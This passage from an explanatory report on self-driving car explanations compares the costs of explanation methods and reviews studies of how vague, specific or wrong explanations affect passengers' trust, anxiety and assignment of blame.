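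Alpamayo 2 Super's labelling results also need confirmation. NVIDIA reports that the model's labels scored 0.652 for similarity to expert labels, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose model. The same article gives the same two numbers for a separate question-answering test, so one pair may be a copying error.

### What rules, trees and concepts cost instead

Transparent methods need few or no written reasons, but they take engineering work to build. The sources discussed here give no engineering hours or budgets for these methods, so the following comparison also has to assume that annotators earn $15 an hour and spend three minutes on each item, and that engineers cost $100 an hour.

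| Method | Work required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, as in BDD-X | 26,000 labels from one annotator each | $19,500 |
| Decision tree, as in Omeiza's commentary system | 2,755 labelled records | $2,100 |
| Concept layer, as in CW-Net | Ten concept definitions at eight hours each | $8,000 |
| Full set of traffic rules | 200 rules at 24 hours each | $480,000 |

Collecting data for the decision tree appears to take little effort because the dataset is small, but the lack of lane-change examples was one of the tree's main weaknesses. This also does not count the instructor's time or the work of programming the system.

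Concept labels can be inexpensive because a program can calculate many of them from logged positions and speeds. CW-Net, for example, uses a three-metre threshold for "close to another vehicle". Engineers define such a concept once and can then apply it to millions of scenes. A concept that takes more interpretation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", needs human examples or careful checking.

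The rules are by far the most expensive item, and 24 hours each may be too low because someone must also test how they interact. The table uses nuTonomy's estimate of about 200 rules. Before generating its simulator labels, for example, the DriveLM team had to write a new rule-based planner because an earlier one scored only 2% on the simulator's official validation routes. The new planner scored 44%, so it was still far from a complete driver.

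However, the $480,000 spent on the rules pays for driving decisions as well as explanations, so it would be unfair to count all of it as a cost of explanation. Once the rules control the car, recording which one applied costs very little. The $19,500 spent on written reasons pays for examples of how people explain driving. These examples don't replace the rules, because the company still needs a separate system to drive the car.

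For a company that already has a driving system, the relevant cost is the cost of what it must add. At $100 an hour, $19,500 would pay for 195 hours of engineering, which could go towards storing the system's inputs and building a tool to rerun decisions with one object removed. In the taxi case, that tool could show whether the pedestrian affected the stop, which another 26,000 written reasons could not.

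## How detailed and mistaken explanations affect the people who receive them

A company may still want the written reasons, because a sentence on a screen might reassure a passenger and a tool for rerunning decisions will not. Researchers have tested the effect of such sentences, mostly in driving simulators and with short videos. They have measured several outcomes:

- **Trust and comfort:** how people feel about relying on the car
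- **Workload:** how much attention the explanation demands
- **Understanding:** whether people know what the car registered and why it acted
- **Prediction:** whether they can tell what the car would do if the scene changed
- **Blame:** whom they hold responsible for a crash

Most of the experiments measured trust or comfort, which have no right answer and which a false explanation can raise. Tests of understanding and prediction can be scored as right or wrong, and so can judgments of blame when the cause of a crash is known. Kenny and colleagues' studies of CW-Net were an exception because they scored people's answers about what the car had registered and what it would do next.

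### Vague and specific explanations in a simulator

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) asked whether passengers are better off not hearing about a car's small mistakes. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 39 people each took three rides of about four to five and a half minutes through the same simulated town. The car announced what it had detected and explained its manoeuvres aloud, for example "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

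The researchers produced the explanations in three steps:

1. A version of the decision-tree program from Omeiza's London commentary study predicted the car's action and put the most important conditions into a sentence.
2. If the prediction was wrong, a set of rules wrote the sentence from the simulator's own record of the scene.
3. The researchers edited the wording and timing to create three kinds of ride.

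| Ride | Wording | Wrong explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Road user", "vehicle", "traffic sign" | None that the wording revealed | "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" |
| Specific, few errors | Exact type of road user, colour of the light | 1 of 22 | "Van ahead on my lane", when it was a car |
| Specific, many errors | As above | 12 of 24 | "Moving because traffic light is switched off on my lane", when it was green |

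The lower error rate was based on published results for recognition software, and the higher one was chosen to see whether it would affect people. The errors never affected the driving, and on every ride the car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions.

After each ride, passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The averages were:

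| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wished to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, many errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious when specific explanations contained many errors than when they contained few. Their feelings of safety and anxiety were almost the same with vague explanations as with specific ones containing few errors, so specific wording alone did not worry them. Their wish to take over differed significantly only between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with specific explanations containing many errors.

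According to the summary of the 2024 preprint, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the paper's tests don't support this. In the journal version, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) claim only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

The ratings also mix several outcomes. One of the three statements in the safety score was "I would trust the vehicle", and one in the anxiety score was about being afraid of not understanding it. No question tested whether passengers understood the vehicle.

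### A calm passenger and a hidden fault

A specific explanation can make a passenger anxious by revealing a fault, while a vague one can keep the passenger calm by hiding it. The experiment provides weaker evidence for the effect of vague explanations, because the researchers never set a known, high error rate for the vague ride. Still, the explanation "traffic sign" is the same whether the software classifies the light as green or switched off, so a passenger cannot react to the difference. One passenger wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better.

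The anxiety is a bad result only if it is unjustified. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues argue that trust should be calibrated, or matched to how well the system works. A car that misidentifies half of what it announces is probably more dangerous than one that makes a single mistake in 22, even if nothing goes wrong during a four-minute ride. The passengers who became anxious were responding sensibly to what they had heard. If the car had made just as many errors on the ride with vague explanations, but the explanations hadn't revealed them, the calmer passengers would have trusted it too much.

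In the invented taxi case, "Stopping for an obstacle" could refer to a pedestrian, a car that wasn't there or a dark patch of road. "Stopping for a car ahead" would alarm a passenger looking at an empty road, but it would also give them a specific error to report. A company that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to choose the vaguer explanation.

Passengers don't reliably catch wrong explanations, though. On the ride with 12 wrong explanations, they pressed the button 4.9 times on average, so even if every press marked an error, they flagged fewer than half. A log of the specific explanations would contain all 12. The researchers recommend systems that adapt to what different people need, which could mean a short message for the passenger and a detailed log for engineers. This would help accountability only if investigators and injured passengers could also get the log, and the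 dispute over Tesla's crash data shows that their access may be contested.

### When the car gives a wrong reason

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied wrong explanations with 232 people, who watched simulated drives online. Each clip lasted 10 to 30 seconds. Every participant saw nine situations in three versions each. The driving was identical in all three, and only the explanation changed:

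- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| Average rating, out of 10 unless marked | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
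| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant. Confidence in the driving fell further when the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

People can be right to rate the driving lower when only the words of the explanation have changed, although this result surprised the researchers. A faithful explanation that mentions a cyclist where there is a pedestrian shows the passenger that the car has misidentified what it saw. But if a separate text generator wrote the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. Passengers cannot tell which is the case, so the quality of the text generator will lead them to trust some good planners too little and some bad ones too much.

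Participants also rated the accuracy of the car's explanations as more important than its driving ability in their decision to rely on it, at about 3.9 versus 3.5 out of 5. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the experiment drew attention to the explanations. If the preference holds outside the experiment, a company could gain more trust by improving its cars' explanations than their driving.

Both this experiment and the simulator study used errors that people could see for themselves, so they measured reactions to implausible explanations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would probably have scored well, as it could with the judges who rated Kim and colleagues' generated sentences. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended not to notice when an explanation was wrong and to believe the system anyway.

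Seeing many wrong explanations did not change participants' general trust in autonomous vehicles between the start and end of the session, but afterward they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

### How much to explain, and when

People may prefer explanations that help them less. In an early simulator experiment that Kaufman and colleagues summarize, Koo and others (2015) gave drivers of a partly automated car messages about what it was doing, why it was doing it, or both. People drove more safely when they received both but preferred hearing only why, so a company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the less safe design.

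More information also takes more attention. In another experiment, with an automated driving coach, Kaufman's group found that people learned from both kinds of information but that too much of it overwhelmed them. Some information may not need words. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunze and others (2019) in which a display at the edge of the driver's view showed how uncertain the car was. The display reduced workload and helped people take over control. For a safety driver, such a signal may be more useful than a spoken or written explanation, although an investigator would learn less from it afterwards.

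In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), all the participants wanted an explanation before a manoeuvre rather than after it. This is practical for a planned lane change but not for an emergency stop. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes 2.8 seconds. A taxi travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 1.4 seconds, so the passenger would hear most of the reason after the car had stopped. An investigator can wait for the explanation, provided the car stores the data behind the decision at the time.

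The same study tested whether more than 60% of people thought that incorrect explanations made them less comfortable, and could not show that this many did. The result doesn't contradict Kaufman and colleagues, because a majority could still have been less comfortable.

### Explanations written by language models

*What's Happening* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write explanations for passengers and presents them as text, sound and images. The paper reports that trust rose by over 8% on average across ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking, and by over 30% in ordinary driving.

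These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that trust rose in all three conditions. If the conditions are weighted equally and the average rise was about 8%, the three changes must add up to about 24%. Trust rose by more than 30% in ordinary driving, so the other two changes would have to add up to a fall of about 6%. The paper may have calculated the two percentages in different ways. But if they are comparable, the explanations helped least in poor visibility and emergency braking, where passengers have the most reason to want them.

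*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) also uses trust as its outcome measure. Participants complete a trust questionnaire before and after they work through driving scenarios and read the system's answers to the same scenarios. A rise in trust would show that the answers were convincing, but the researchers would have to include some fluent, plausible but wrong answers to find out whether participants trusted the right ones.

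### Short rides without danger

Participants in the simulator and online experiments knew they could not get hurt. Only two of the 39 passengers in Omeiza and colleagues' study had been in an autonomous vehicle before, so the group's reactions may partly reflect novelty. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had an average age of 23.6, and some were students who took part for course credit.

Both experiments also made people pay unusual attention to the explanations. Omeiza and colleagues asked passengers whether the explanations had made them more or less anxious. Kaufman and colleagues showed participants the same drive with three different explanations, which made the wrong ones easier to notice. A real passenger hears only one, perhaps while looking at a phone. The differences in scores between versions are therefore more credible than the scores themselves, but even those differences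 may be smaller in a real taxi.

Sessions this short also cannot show what happens over months of use. Passengers might stop listening, or a single wrong explanation might stand out more after hundreds of correct ones.

### Whom people blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explanations shift blame, using hiring and medical cases rather than driving. In their first experiment, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. The system gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or cited her being a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

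The ordinary reason did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone. The discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system. The version that people read accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. In a second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital system that classified a patient with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. A discriminatory reason again increased blame for the developer, while blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

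These results weaken the hope that any explanation will direct people to the responsible company. They also give little support to the group's earlier worry that a system that gives reasons will be blamed itself. Blame shifted when the reason exposed wrongdoing. If the same holds for driving, "Braking for a pedestrian" would leave the taxi company's share of the blame about the same, while "Braking for a car that was not there" would increase it. This extrapolates from discrimination to a malfunction, but it suggests that vague wording could protect a company from blame as well as from complaints.

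Lima and colleagues (2022) describe another risk, that explanations may make the people affected by a decision seem to have been in control of it. For example, someone who hears that the taxi would have driven on if the pedestrian had stood further from the kerb might conclude that the pedestrian should have moved.

Most studies of blame in driving have not varied the explanation participants receive. When a person and a machine share control, the person tends to get most of the blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 250 participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that people blamed the human more when both the human and the car had made a mistake. A safety driver could therefore be blamed for faults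 in the maker's software.

The pattern changes when people compare a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. In one experiment in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research by Li and others in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an autonomous vehicle caused it.

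Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that blaming one party can also reduce the blame for another, whether the parties are humans or machines. This would help explain why Cruise's staff were eager to correct news stories that left out the Nissan. An on-screen explanation that mentions a pedestrian could unintentionally have a similar effect.

How a car talks might matter too. Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed people animations of a crash, varying the car's conversational style and whether a humanoid robot was present. After testing 147 of a planned 300 participants, they had found no direct effect on trust and only a possible effect on blame. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) report in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that people already explain such cars' actions in terms of purposes. Phrases such as "my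 lane" may encourage this.

None of these driving experiments tested whether an explanation helps people blame the right party. Researchers could test this with the taxi case by showing three groups the same crash, caused by a phantom car. One group would get no explanation, another the plausible explanation about the pedestrian, and the third the faithful explanation about the phantom. The researchers could then count how many people in each group held the taxi company responsible.
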